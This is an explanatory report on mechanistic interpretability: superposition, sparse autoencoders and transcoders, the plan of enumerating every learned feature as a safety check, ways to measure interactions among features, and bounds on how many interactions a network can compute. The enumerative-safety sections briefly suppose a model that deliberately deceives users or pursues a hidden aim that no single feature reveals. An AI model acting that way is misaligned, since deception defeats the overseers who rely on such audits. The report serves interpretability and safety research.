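# How Interactions Multiply Among Millions of Learned Features, and What Could Keep Them Countable

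## Background: learned features and the plan to check every one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of parts that a person can understand. It works from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers for each token through all its layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. The vector's length is the model's width, d, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

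Single numbers in these vectors, and single neurons in the MLPs, rarely have one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network uses more feature directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap.

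### Superposition

The idea assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If concept i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum of xᵢWᵢ over all concepts. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles, and a network can use those too. This causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, every concept with an overlapping direction appears slightly present as well.

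Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when that price is worth paying. They trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. For a single feature i, the two lines combine to

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

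with the sum running over every other feature j. That sum is the interference. A slightly negative bᵢ pushes small amounts of it below zero, where the ReLU erases them, but this works only while few of the other features are non-zero at once.

In the experiments, each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and some features counted for more than others in the training loss. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions and later in more crowded arrangements. The same network without the ReLU never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues suspected that language suits superposition well. A language model, for example, has information on people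 so little known that they presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. They also thought it very unclear how much of the toy results carries over to real networks.

### From an activation to a short list of features

Because of superposition, interpreting a model requires recovering a long list of concepts from a much shorter list of d numbers. This is possible only because almost every entry in the long list is zero, and even then the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Bricken and colleagues therefore used an approximate method, a small network with one hidden layer called a sparse autoencoder. They also preferred a weak method because the language model is certainly not solving NP-hard problems inside its layers, so a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access.

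A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, f is a list of n numbers with n much larger than d, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Entry i of f is the activation of feature i. It depends on how far x points along row i of W_enc, the feature's input direction. The decoder then multiplies it by column i of W_dec, the feature's output direction, and adds up the results. The function σ keeps most of the entries at zero. Early autoencoders used a plain ReLU and a training penalty on the size of the activations. TopK, a later choice, keeps the k largest entries and discards the others, while JumpReLU discards every entry below a threshold that training sets separately for each feature. The loss for a JumpReLU autoencoder is

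‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ counts the non-zero entries and λ sets the exchange rate between an accurate reconstruction and a short list.

A feature is one learned unit of this kind, with a direction in activation space and an activation on each token. Many papers use the term "latent" instead; McDougall and colleagues do so to distinguish the learned unit from the concept it may or may not match. The full set of n features is a dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of features active per token.

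A transcoder uses the same two formulas, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP and is trained to match what the MLP computes from it. This makes it easier to trace how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. MLPs are nonlinear, so a researcher would otherwise have to follow the effect through every MLP in between. If the researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes the attention patterns and normalization at their values for a given prompt, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a constant.

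In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the design across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained, for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has n = 30 million features over all layers and an L0 of 235, so about one feature in 128,000 is active on an average token. These values of n and L0 make a convenient test case for arguments about combinations of features.

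The reconstruction is far from exact, with a normalized error of 21.7 percent. Inspecting all 30 million features would not reveal any of the model's computation that falls within that error. A dictionary of 10 million features for a smaller, 18-layer model did better, with an L0 of 88 and an error of about 11.5 percent. When the researchers replaced that model's MLPs with the dictionary, the most likely next token still matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, though they had excluded the easy ones.

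### How large the dictionaries have become

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model, and studied 4,096 features closely. By May 2024 Anthropic had trained one with 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. That August Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) released more than 30 million features, but these came from more than 400 autoencoders for different parts of the Gemma 2 models, and many of them probably overlap.

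Since then, open releases have expanded the coverage of models and layers more than the width of dictionaries. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. Its widest single dictionaries have about a million features. Its cross-layer transcoders, which exist only for the two smallest models, have at most about half a million. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features each, 32 times the width d, of which 128 are active on any token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of two small Qwen3 models at three points per layer. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing dictionaries, lists others for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Building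 dictionaries for very large models takes substantial resources. According to *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Goodfire had to collect activations on 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression, for a first pass over a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking.

The number of learned features can differ from the number of concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" when its input and output directions are both close to those of a single MLP neuron, and it finds many such features. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one general feature into several narrower ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines the possibility that some concepts are multi-dimensional, such as a curve of related values, rather than single directions. A dictionary could then use a great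 many features to cover one such curve and have none for rare concepts.

### Enumerative safety

Part of the motive for building these lists is safety. A developer would like to know that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, but testing cannot establish this, because the inputs that matter may be ones that nobody tried. Elhage and colleagues suggested another approach in 2022. If one could list all the features of a model, a statement about every feature would cover the model's behaviour on every input, including dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They called the ability to quantify over features "a powerful primitive for making claims about model behavior", and it is why they treated superposition as a safety problem. In a network without superposition, each neuron stands for one concept, so listing the features would just mean listing the neurons.

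The approach later became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes how it could show that a model is safe because all its features are safe and suited to the task, or unsafe because at least one is harmful or has unknown behaviour. Researchers work with features because activation space is too large to search, as its volume grows exponentially with the size of the model. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to understand such a space unless it splits into independent components, each of which a person can understand alone. Their argument depends heavily on the components being independent.

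A footnote in the 2022 proposal already qualified the plan. A model that represents the world will also represent unsavoury behaviour, so nobody should expect, or even want, a "deceptive behavior" feature to be missing. The claim worth making is that such features take no part in certain circuits, which are sets of connected features that together carry out a computation. So from the start, the plan called for claims about how features connect.

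### What the plan assumes

A complete list of features would fully describe a model only if everything the model computes with appears as a direction in activation space, and a person can understand each direction by studying that feature alone. The strong feature hypothesis is that both conditions hold. There is good evidence, much of it from the dictionaries themselves, that networks represent many concepts as directions, but not that they represent everything they compute with this way.

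There are several reasons to doubt this plan. If a model represents ten colours and ten shapes with twenty directions, a wide enough dictionary could still give each of the hundred coloured shapes its own feature, and in the limit could give one to every training example. The catalogue would grow longer while describing the model's workings less accurately. Some directions may also be used in a computation without matching anything in the text, like a running count in a loop, and a researcher who studied the passages where such a feature is active would probably not recognise it. The same feature may also play different roles in different circuits.

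A deeper doubt is that a system can have a disposition without storing it anywhere. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may contain no item that corresponds to the reason for its move, because the reason is spread over the whole search. If a language model pursued an aim this way, a perfect list of its features could leave the aim out. Researchers can still use a dictionary to look for examples of worrying representations, since one clear example is enough, but a guarantee requires a complete list.

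Even with a complete list of correctly labelled features, an inspector could miss what the features do together. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that spots weapons. Situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, probably draws on features for the date, the place and the user's needs, which are useful and don't look alarming. The essay concludes that a system can be deceptive even if no single part of it is dangerous. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a short teaching text, similarly argues that risk comes more often from high-level behaviours than from individual features.

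The essay also argued that superposition would force researchers to examine every set of neurons. Dictionaries have partly solved this, since one feature can now replace a whole pattern of neurons, but the same problem arises with sets of features.

In a harmless example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found some features that favour answers in roughly the right range and others that favour answers ending in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Almost no feature represents the full sum, 95, until the very last layers, so someone inspecting the earlier features one at a time would usually see only part of the answer.

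### What its proponents answer

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) considers what to do if there are too many features to understand. Olah hopes that structure among the features will help. Features often come in families: a vision network may contain the same detector at many orientations, and some neurons in language models fit the pattern "token X in language Y". The weights between such features follow the same pattern, so a researcher might study a family and its connections once, much as one can understand a large database without reading every entry. Related features may also connect more strongly to one another than to unrelated ones, in which case researchers could use the weights to group features into something like regions. If none of this works, AI systems could inspect the features, though Olah is wary of relying on AI to audit AI. He describes the whole route from features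 to safety as "vague" and "highly speculative".

The evidence for families comes mostly from vision models, and families help only if their members also behave alike when combined with other features. Ameisen and colleagues worked more modestly, studying combinations on one prompt at a time. They draw a graph of the active features and their effects on each other. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, but they can usually discard nine nodes in ten and lose only about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains. This gives a usable account of how the features interacted on that prompt, but the account does not extend to other prompts. Elhage and colleagues had insisted that safety claims need explanations that hold over the full range of inputs and beyond it.

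Claims that broad require studying the weights between features, which are the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found many connections that seem to exist only because the features' directions overlap. When they kept only the 2,931 features in the 18-layer model that are active on simple addition problems, most of the remaining connections made sense.

The analysis of addition succeeded by discarding nearly all the features, but a guarantee about a whole model cannot start that way. It would have to cover the pairs, triples and larger sets that 30 million features can form, which are too many to inspect one by one. Most of those sets may not matter, if their members are never active together, if no real connection joins them, or if their joint effect adds nothing to their separate effects. Under what conditions do so few sets matter that someone could check them all?

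## What counts as an interaction between features

To decide whether only a few sets of features matter, we need a test for whether a given set matters, and researchers use "interaction" for several different tests. Two features may be active on the same token, which is called co-activation. They may have a virtual weight between them, which is a fixed linear connection from one feature's output direction to the other's input direction. Their joint effect on the model's output may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A third feature may respond to their combination. These can occur together, but each can also occur alone.

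### One without the others

**Co-activation.** Suppose one feature marks French text and another, in the same layer, marks text inside quotation marks. Both are active on every word of a French quotation. The French feature raises the logits of French words (a logit is the score a model gives a candidate next token before it turns the scores into probabilities). The quotation feature raises only the logit of the closing mark. Each logit is the sum of the separate effects. No virtual weight connects the two features, because virtual weights run from earlier layers to later ones. The dictionary also needs no feature for French quotations.

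**A virtual weight.** In a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is

V = ⟨Σ W_dec(s, ℓ), W_enc(t)⟩

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that are never active together on real text can still have large virtual weights between them. The same can happen between a token and an output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model in which the largest such weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

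A researcher can add two features to a model's activations, a technique known as steering, even if the two never occur together in real text. If both raise the same token's logit, the token's probability can rise by much more than the sum of the rises each feature causes alone. This joint effect occurs because the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, is nonlinear, so it requires neither a weight between the features nor a third feature.

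Two features can have a joint effect through a third. In the earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, one feature on the first number represents its final 6 and another on the second number represents its final 9. A "lookup" feature on the equals sign is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The two digit features are on different tokens, so they do not co-activate in the strict sense. The lookup feature needs a connection from each digit feature, but the digit features need no connection to each other. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either digit feature also suppressed the lookup feature. The pair has a joint effect on the logits of numbers ending in 5, but it would have none on an output that the lookup feature does not influence.

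A feature can respond to a combination of two others because it has a threshold. Suppose that A and B each add 1 to the input of a feature C, whose threshold is 1.5. C's input is 0, 1 or 2 when neither, one or both of them are active, which is additive, but its activation is 0, 0 or 2. The additive input also limits what one feature can compute in a single step. C's input with A alone plus its input with B alone equals its input with both plus its input with neither. If both single cases exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it as well, so C cannot respond only to "exactly one of A and B". Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It explains why their addition circuits need lookup features, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also responding to some pairs with a different sum.

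Some researchers include feature combinations in the dictionary. For example, the decoder in *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for products of feature activations. One learned term combines a coffee feature and a star feature in contexts about Starbucks. In general, the learned terms do not simply reproduce how often features co-occur.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses "interaction" in another sense. Its crosscoders are dictionaries that reconstruct several layers from one set of features. At each MLP neuron, the method treats the feature with the largest influence as if it acted alone and counts every other feature's influence as an interaction with it. The resulting number bounds an approximation error, so it can be large even when the features have no joint effect. For example, if a neuron's input stays well above zero whichever features are on, the ReLU passes the sum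 through unchanged and the features' effects add.

### The finite difference

A joint effect can be measured by switching features on and off. Let g be any number read from the model's output, with g(A) its value when A is on and B is off, and so on. Together the two features change the output by g(AB) − g(neither). Subtracting the two separate changes leaves

interaction of A and B = g(AB) − g(A) − g(B) + g(neither)

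This is also A's effect when B is on minus A's effect when B is off, so it is zero if B doesn't change A's effect.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the general form for a set S:

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) g(L)

with the sum running over every subset L of S, including the empty one. For three features it is

g(ABC) − g(AB) − g(AC) − g(BC) + g(A) + g(B) + g(C) − g(none)

which is what remains after the three single effects and the three pair interactions. A pair requires four measurements, a triple eight, and a set of k features 2^k.

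The formula gives these values for three logical functions, where XOR is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are on:

| Function | Neither | One on | Both on | Interaction of two | Interaction of three, for the three-input version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | +4 |

A positive value for a pair means that the two features have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that they are partly redundant or cancel each other. Signs are harder to interpret for triples. In a three-input OR, each feature alone contributes 1 and each pair contributes −1. These sum to 0, so the triple must contribute +1 to give the correct output of 1. In a three-input AND, the triple also contributes +1, but no single feature or pair has any effect.

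### The scale of measurement

Suppose two features each add 2 to a token's logit, which starts at −4, and the only alternative token has a logit of 0. The table shows the token's logit, its probability, and the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) if that token is correct.

| Measured output | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
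| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.280 |
| Loss | 4.018 | 2.127 | 2.127 | 0.693 | +0.457 |

The features do not interact when measured in logits, but they reinforce each other in probability. They look partly redundant in loss, because together they reduce it by 3.33, which is less than the 3.78 their separate reductions add up to. If the logit had started at 0, the interaction in probability would have been −0.28.

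This matters in practice because many studies measure a feature's importance by its effect on the loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split features' contributions into a part along one dominant direction in activation space and a part perpendicular to it, then removed the parts separately and together. For the 50 most important features in the small model Pythia-70M, the separate effects summed to 1.99, compared with 1.86 when both parts were removed together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.73 and 0.83. Since the effects of two parts of the same contribution don't add up, the effects of two different features can't be expected to either.

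Some interactions remain whatever scale the output is measured on. In AND, feature A has no effect when B is off and some effect when B is on, and no increasing function of the output can make those two effects equal. The same is true of OR and XOR. The interaction in the table above disappears with the right choice of scale, so it is not evidence of a connection between the two features inside the model.

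Logits are the natural output to measure because they are the last quantities that features contribute to by addition. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove that feature effects add exactly if the measured output is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. In their main experiments they measure a token's logit or the difference between two logits, so any interaction they find comes from the model's nonlinear steps and not from the final conversion to probabilities.

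### The background

How a pair of features interacts can also depend on which other features are on. For example, the majority function of three features A, B and C outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. With C off, the output needs both A and B, so the pair behaves like AND and has an interaction of +1. With C on, either A or B is enough, so the pair behaves like OR and has an interaction of −1. The average over C's two states is zero, although A and B interact in both.

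Ma and colleagues take the 16 most active features on a prompt and keep or remove random subsets of them, holding the rest of the activation fixed. Each pair term is an average over these subsets, so it can be zero if the pair's interaction changes sign from one subset to another. For example, the majority function has no pair terms in a Fourier expansion, which describes a function through such averages. Average interactions are useful for predicting typical behaviour, but they can't rule out a strong interaction in a particular context.

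### What removing a feature means

Dictionary features have a natural "off" value, zero, but a researcher can also remove a feature by setting it to its average, or to its value on another prompt. The choice changes the measured interaction. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, x₁x₂, and both equal 3 on a prompt. If removed activations are set to 0, neither feature has a separate effect and the interaction is 9. If they are set to an average of 1, each feature has a separate effect of 2 and the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. In general, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, a term βx₁x₂ has an interaction of β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the values that stand for "removed".

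Another option is to fill in the missing feature with typical values given the features that remain. The measured interaction then depends on co-activation again. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, both features equal 1 on this prompt, both average 0, and the two always match. The output predicted from either one alone is 2, so the formula gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2 even though the function only adds. Fumagalli and colleagues show that correlated features produce such interactions even in a purely linear function.

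The choice of replacement can make a large difference in real models. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) removed attention heads and MLP layers from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of predicting which of two people a sentence should name next. They tested several kinds of removal, including replacing a component's output with zero, with its average, and with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, the least damaging constant had 11 percent of the measured effect of zero and 33 percent of the effect of the average. They attribute the excess to "spoofing", in which a badly chosen replacement deletes information and can also give later layers misleading information. A pair interaction measured this way could reflect two misleading signals as much as two missing ones. The gap may be smaller for dictionary features, which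 are zero on most tokens, than for the whole components they studied, whose outputs are seldom zero. But setting such a feature to its average changes the score even where the feature was never active, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes.

Ma and colleagues remove a feature by subtracting its contribution (its activation times its output direction) from the model's actual activation. This keeps the reconstruction error, which would be lost if they rebuilt the activation from the retained features alone. In that case, even with all features on, they would be testing the dictionary's approximation instead of the model.

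### Interaction indices in explainable AI

Explainable AI often attributes a prediction to parts of the input, such as single words, and it also has a family of formulas for interactions. These come from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Most are weighted averages of the finite difference over backgrounds. They all give the same answer when there are only two features, but their answers differ when there is a third. The table shows their results for a pair of features in the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 0 or 1, and in the majority function.

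| Measure | What it gives for a pair | Sum with a triple term | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite difference, others off | The extra effect when nothing else is on | 0 | +1 |
| Finite difference, others on | The extra effect in the full context | c | −1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | The average extra effect, with every background equally likely | c/2 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | The average extra effect, with every size of background equally likely | c/2 | 0 |
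| Shapley–Taylor index | The pair's share of the total output, with higher-order effects credited to pairs | c/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | The pair's coefficient in the best approximation that uses only single features and pairs | c/2 | 0 |

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object that the Shapley interaction index gives zero for every pair in a function built entirely from interactions, although zero is correct as a measure of what a pair does on average. They also object that its pair values for the sum add up to 3c/2, more than the term they are meant to explain. The Shapley–Taylor index they propose always adds up to the total, but it does so by crediting a three-way effect to pairs, which is unhelpful to someone who wants to know whether triples need checking.

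A safety check would usually need the largest interaction in any background that can actually occur, and none of the averages gives that. The finite difference on a stated background at least gives an exact value for that background, and it separates pairwise interactions from three-way ones.

### The definition used from here on

In this report, an interaction is the finite difference of an output g over a set of features, and its order is the number of features in the set. Unless a study made other choices, the output is a logit or a difference between two logits, and the background is everything else in the activation, as the model computed it on that prompt. Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution and leaving the rest unchanged, including the reconstruction error. The report does not call co-activation or virtual weights interactions. A feature that responds to a combination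 is an ordinary dictionary entry, and its activation can be the output g when studying how other features combine to activate it.

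## How many combinations exist, and how many a network has room for

### Counting the sets

A dictionary of n features contains

C(n, k) = n(n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − k + 1) / k!

different sets of k features. For pairs the formula reduces to n(n − 1)/2, and for triples to n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Each step up in order multiplies the count by roughly n divided by the new order, so a dictionary of 30 million features has about 10 million times as many triples as pairs.

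| Dictionary size n | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 7.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 million | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10²² |
| 30 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 billion | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10³⁴ |

Doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features, but it multiplies the pairs by 4, the triples by 8 and the sets of k features by 2ᵏ. Dictionaries may well keep growing, because large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, and quite likely orders of magnitude more, according to Adler and Shavit (2024) in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Rare concepts need especially large dictionaries. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* recalls Anthropic suggesting that it takes a dictionary of about a billion features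 to capture a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Far fewer combinations occur on a single token. In the 30-million-feature dictionary of Ameisen and colleagues, the 235 features active on an average token form 27,495 pairs and about 2.1 million triples, which a computer can easily list. (The average number of pairs per token is somewhat higher, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of active features.) One token contains about one in 16 billion of the dictionary's pairs. If no pair or triple ever repeated, it would take about 16 billion tokens to cover every pair and about 2 × 10¹⁵ to cover every triple.

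Sparsity does not help as much with larger sets. The same 235 features have 2²³⁵ subsets, or about 5.5 × 10⁷⁰. Finding the joint interaction of everything active on one token would take one measurement for each subset. An inspector needs both a short list of active features and some reason to stop at pairs or triples to make the sets on a token countable. The single-token count also leaves out combinations of features on different tokens, such as the two digit features in the addition example.

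### How many pairs the parameters can single out

Most of these sets of features may have no joint effect worth recording. A network's parameters limit how many can have one, because they must encode every interaction the network has. The estimates in this subsection are this report's own calculations.

Suppose that m of the N possible pairs interact, and that no pattern predicts which ones. There are C(N, m) possible lists of m pairs. Parameters with B bits in total have only 2ᴮ different settings, so they can produce at most 2ᴮ different lists. Telling all the lists apart takes

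log₂ C(N, m) ≈ m log₂(eN/m) bits

where e is about 2.718 and the approximation holds when m is much smaller than N. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹² bits. With 30 million features, singling out one pair costs about 13 bits, so the parameters can specify at most about 1.2 × 10¹¹ pairs. That is slightly more than one pair per parameter, and about 0.03 percent of the 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs that exist.

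The share of pairs a model can single out falls quickly as the dictionary grows. With a billion features, the same model could single out at most 6.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs, or 0.00001 percent of all pairs. For triples at 30 million features, the limit is about 4.2 × 10¹⁰, roughly one in 10¹¹. For pairs, the limit matters only above about 1.8 million features. With a million features, storing a yes or no for every pair takes 5 × 10¹¹ bits, a third of what the model has.

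The true number must be lower, because the parameters also have to store facts, grammar and everything else the model has learned, and because the estimate leaves out the space needed to store each interaction's strength. The dictionary adds no room, because training derives it from the model's activations. But a list of 1.2 × 10¹¹ pairs would still be far too long to read, and the estimate doesn't identify which pairs belong on it.

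A network's parameters limit only the number of irregular interactions it can hold, because a single rule can create any number of regular ones and has to be stored only once. Similarly, one rule covers all the regular verbs of a language, while speakers have to memorise the irregular ones individually. Suppose a model has features for 100 languages and 10,000 words, and every language feature combines with every word feature in the same way. Listing the resulting million interactions as arbitrary pairs would take about 30 million bits. Naming the 10,100 features involved takes about 25 bits each, or about 250,000 bits in total, and the rule for combining them adds little. An inspector could hope to check a regular family of interactions through its rule, as Olah suggested for families of features, but would need to check irregular interactions one at a time.

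### Computing every pair with few neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied a task they named Universal AND. A layer receives n features, each either 0 or 1, with at most s of them on, and it must make the AND of every pair available to later layers. A layer could use one neuron for each pair, since ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 only when both A and B are on, but with 30 million features this would take 4.5 × 10¹⁴ neurons. Hänni and colleagues found a way to share neurons among pairs. This is an example of computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more new features than it has neurons.

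In their construction, each neuron reads a random selection of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two of the features it reads are on. One neuron can't show which two, but the average output of all the neurons that read both A and B is a good estimate of A AND B. If A and B are both on, every neuron in that group outputs at least 1. If A is on with some other feature C, only the neurons that also read C respond, and they are a small part of the group. Every pair has its own group, and the groups overlap heavily. The scheme depends on sparsity, because if many features were on at once, most neurons would be active most of the time and every average would be high.

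Their theorems differ in the form of the inputs and the number of layers. In the table, ε is the largest error allowed in a linear readout of any AND, and "about" means up to factors that are powers of log n. In the one-layer results, s stays fixed while n grows.

| Setting | Neurons needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, each input feature on its own dimension | On the order of log⁸ n / ε² | Every AND is within ε on every input with at most s features on |
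| One layer, inputs in superposition | About √n / ε² | Same |
| One layer with random weights, each input feature on its own dimension | About 1/ε² | Same, apart from a negligible chance of unlucky weights |
| Many layers, computing a circuit with n features per layer | About n^(2/3) s² | Within ε on all but a negligible share of inputs that keep at most s features on throughout |

For superposed inputs, the paper's abstract gives a looser figure of n^(2/3) neurons instead of √n. The circuit with many layers needs more neurons because small readout errors can grow from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues add a correction layer after each computing layer to push slightly wrong values back towards 0 or 1.

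These results hold for very large n, and the savings are smaller at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that log⁸ n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when n is a million. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, so sharing neurons would reduce the number needed by a factor of 20 if the theorem's unstated constant were 1. Requiring an error of at most 0.1 multiplies the number of neurons by 100, which eliminates the saving. The theorem shows that the required width can grow much more slowly than the number of pairs, but it doesn't show that a network of today's size would save any neurons.

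### Computing a chosen list of pairs

A network that needs particular combinations must have enough parameters to specify which ones. Adler and Shavit prove that for almost every ordered list of m pairs, a network that computes those pairs and outputs them in that order needs on the order of m log m bits of parameters. If the network has a constant number of layers and stores each parameter in a constant number of bits, it needs on the order of √(m log m) neurons. So d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d chosen features, although d dimensions can store a number of features that grows exponentially with d.

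The proof treats the network as a way to send a message. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a code that assigns a different list of pairs to every possible message. Alice sends Bob the parameters of a network that computes the list for her message. Bob runs the network on every input to find the list, then looks up the message. If the parameters were shorter than the message, Alice would have compressed arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

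The result holds even if the network makes many mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on m inputs, one for each pair on the list, with only that pair switched on. They allow wrong answers on any fixed share of these inputs below one half. To do this, they use only lists that differ from one another on enough inputs that Bob can still identify the right list by finding the nearest match. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter and the network makes no errors, their bound becomes m log₂(N/m) bits, essentially the estimate in the previous subsection. If it errs on less than one eighth of the inputs, they still prove a bound proportional to m, provided that m is at most half of N.

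This lower bound is compatible with Universal AND because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks differ. With m equal to all N pairs, √m is about 0.7n, so the bound requires more neurons than there are features, whereas Hänni and colleagues need only about √n. But Universal AND is one fixed function, so no parameters are needed to select it from alternatives. Adler and Shavit's theorem applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list. A particular list can need a much smaller network, which is the loophole described earlier.

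The Universal AND figures also leave out the parameters needed to use the ANDs. Each pair has its own readout, a list of the neurons to average, and a later layer that uses the AND of A and B must contain that readout in its weights. Computing all the pairs is easy because one rule does it, but selecting which ones to use takes parameters.

The theories also differ on how much a deep network can compute. Hänni and colleagues get about d^1.5 features per layer from d neurons, and Adler and Shavit get nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) connects the higher figure to thresholding, in which the network rounds its results to 0 or 1 after every stage. Shi and colleagues answer that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because a threshold also makes a linear readout exact if the readout's error is below one half. They attribute the difference to the tasks, the allowed inputs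 and how each paper counts resources.

### Feature channels

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their lower bound. These compute any list of m pairs without error, using on the order of √m log m neurons in a constant number of layers, and they can be chained so that each network's output feeds the next. The proof assumes that at most two input features are active. Allowing s active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of s·2ˢ·log n. With 235 active features, that factor is more than 10⁷³, so the construction offers no practical guarantee for language models.

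The main technique gives each output its own set of neurons, called its code. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call the technique feature channel coding and illustrate it with a layer that computes x₃ AND x₆, whose code is neurons 4 and 10. The weights from x₃ and x₆ are 1 for those two neurons and 0 for all others, and every neuron has a bias of −1. Neurons 4 and 10 therefore each receive 2 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are on, and 0 when only one is on.

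Interference arises where codes overlap. Suppose the code for x₂ AND x₄ consists of neurons 4 and 7. If x₂ and x₃ are on, neuron 4 receives 2 − 1 = 1 although neither AND is true. Neurons 7 and 10 stay at 0, so each output gets half of its full signal. Longer codes with small overlaps reduce this fraction. The method works best for inputs that take part in few outputs. For an input that takes part in many, Adler and Shavit assign the code to the input instead, as Hänni and colleagues do, and compute each AND in the neurons that its inputs' codes share.

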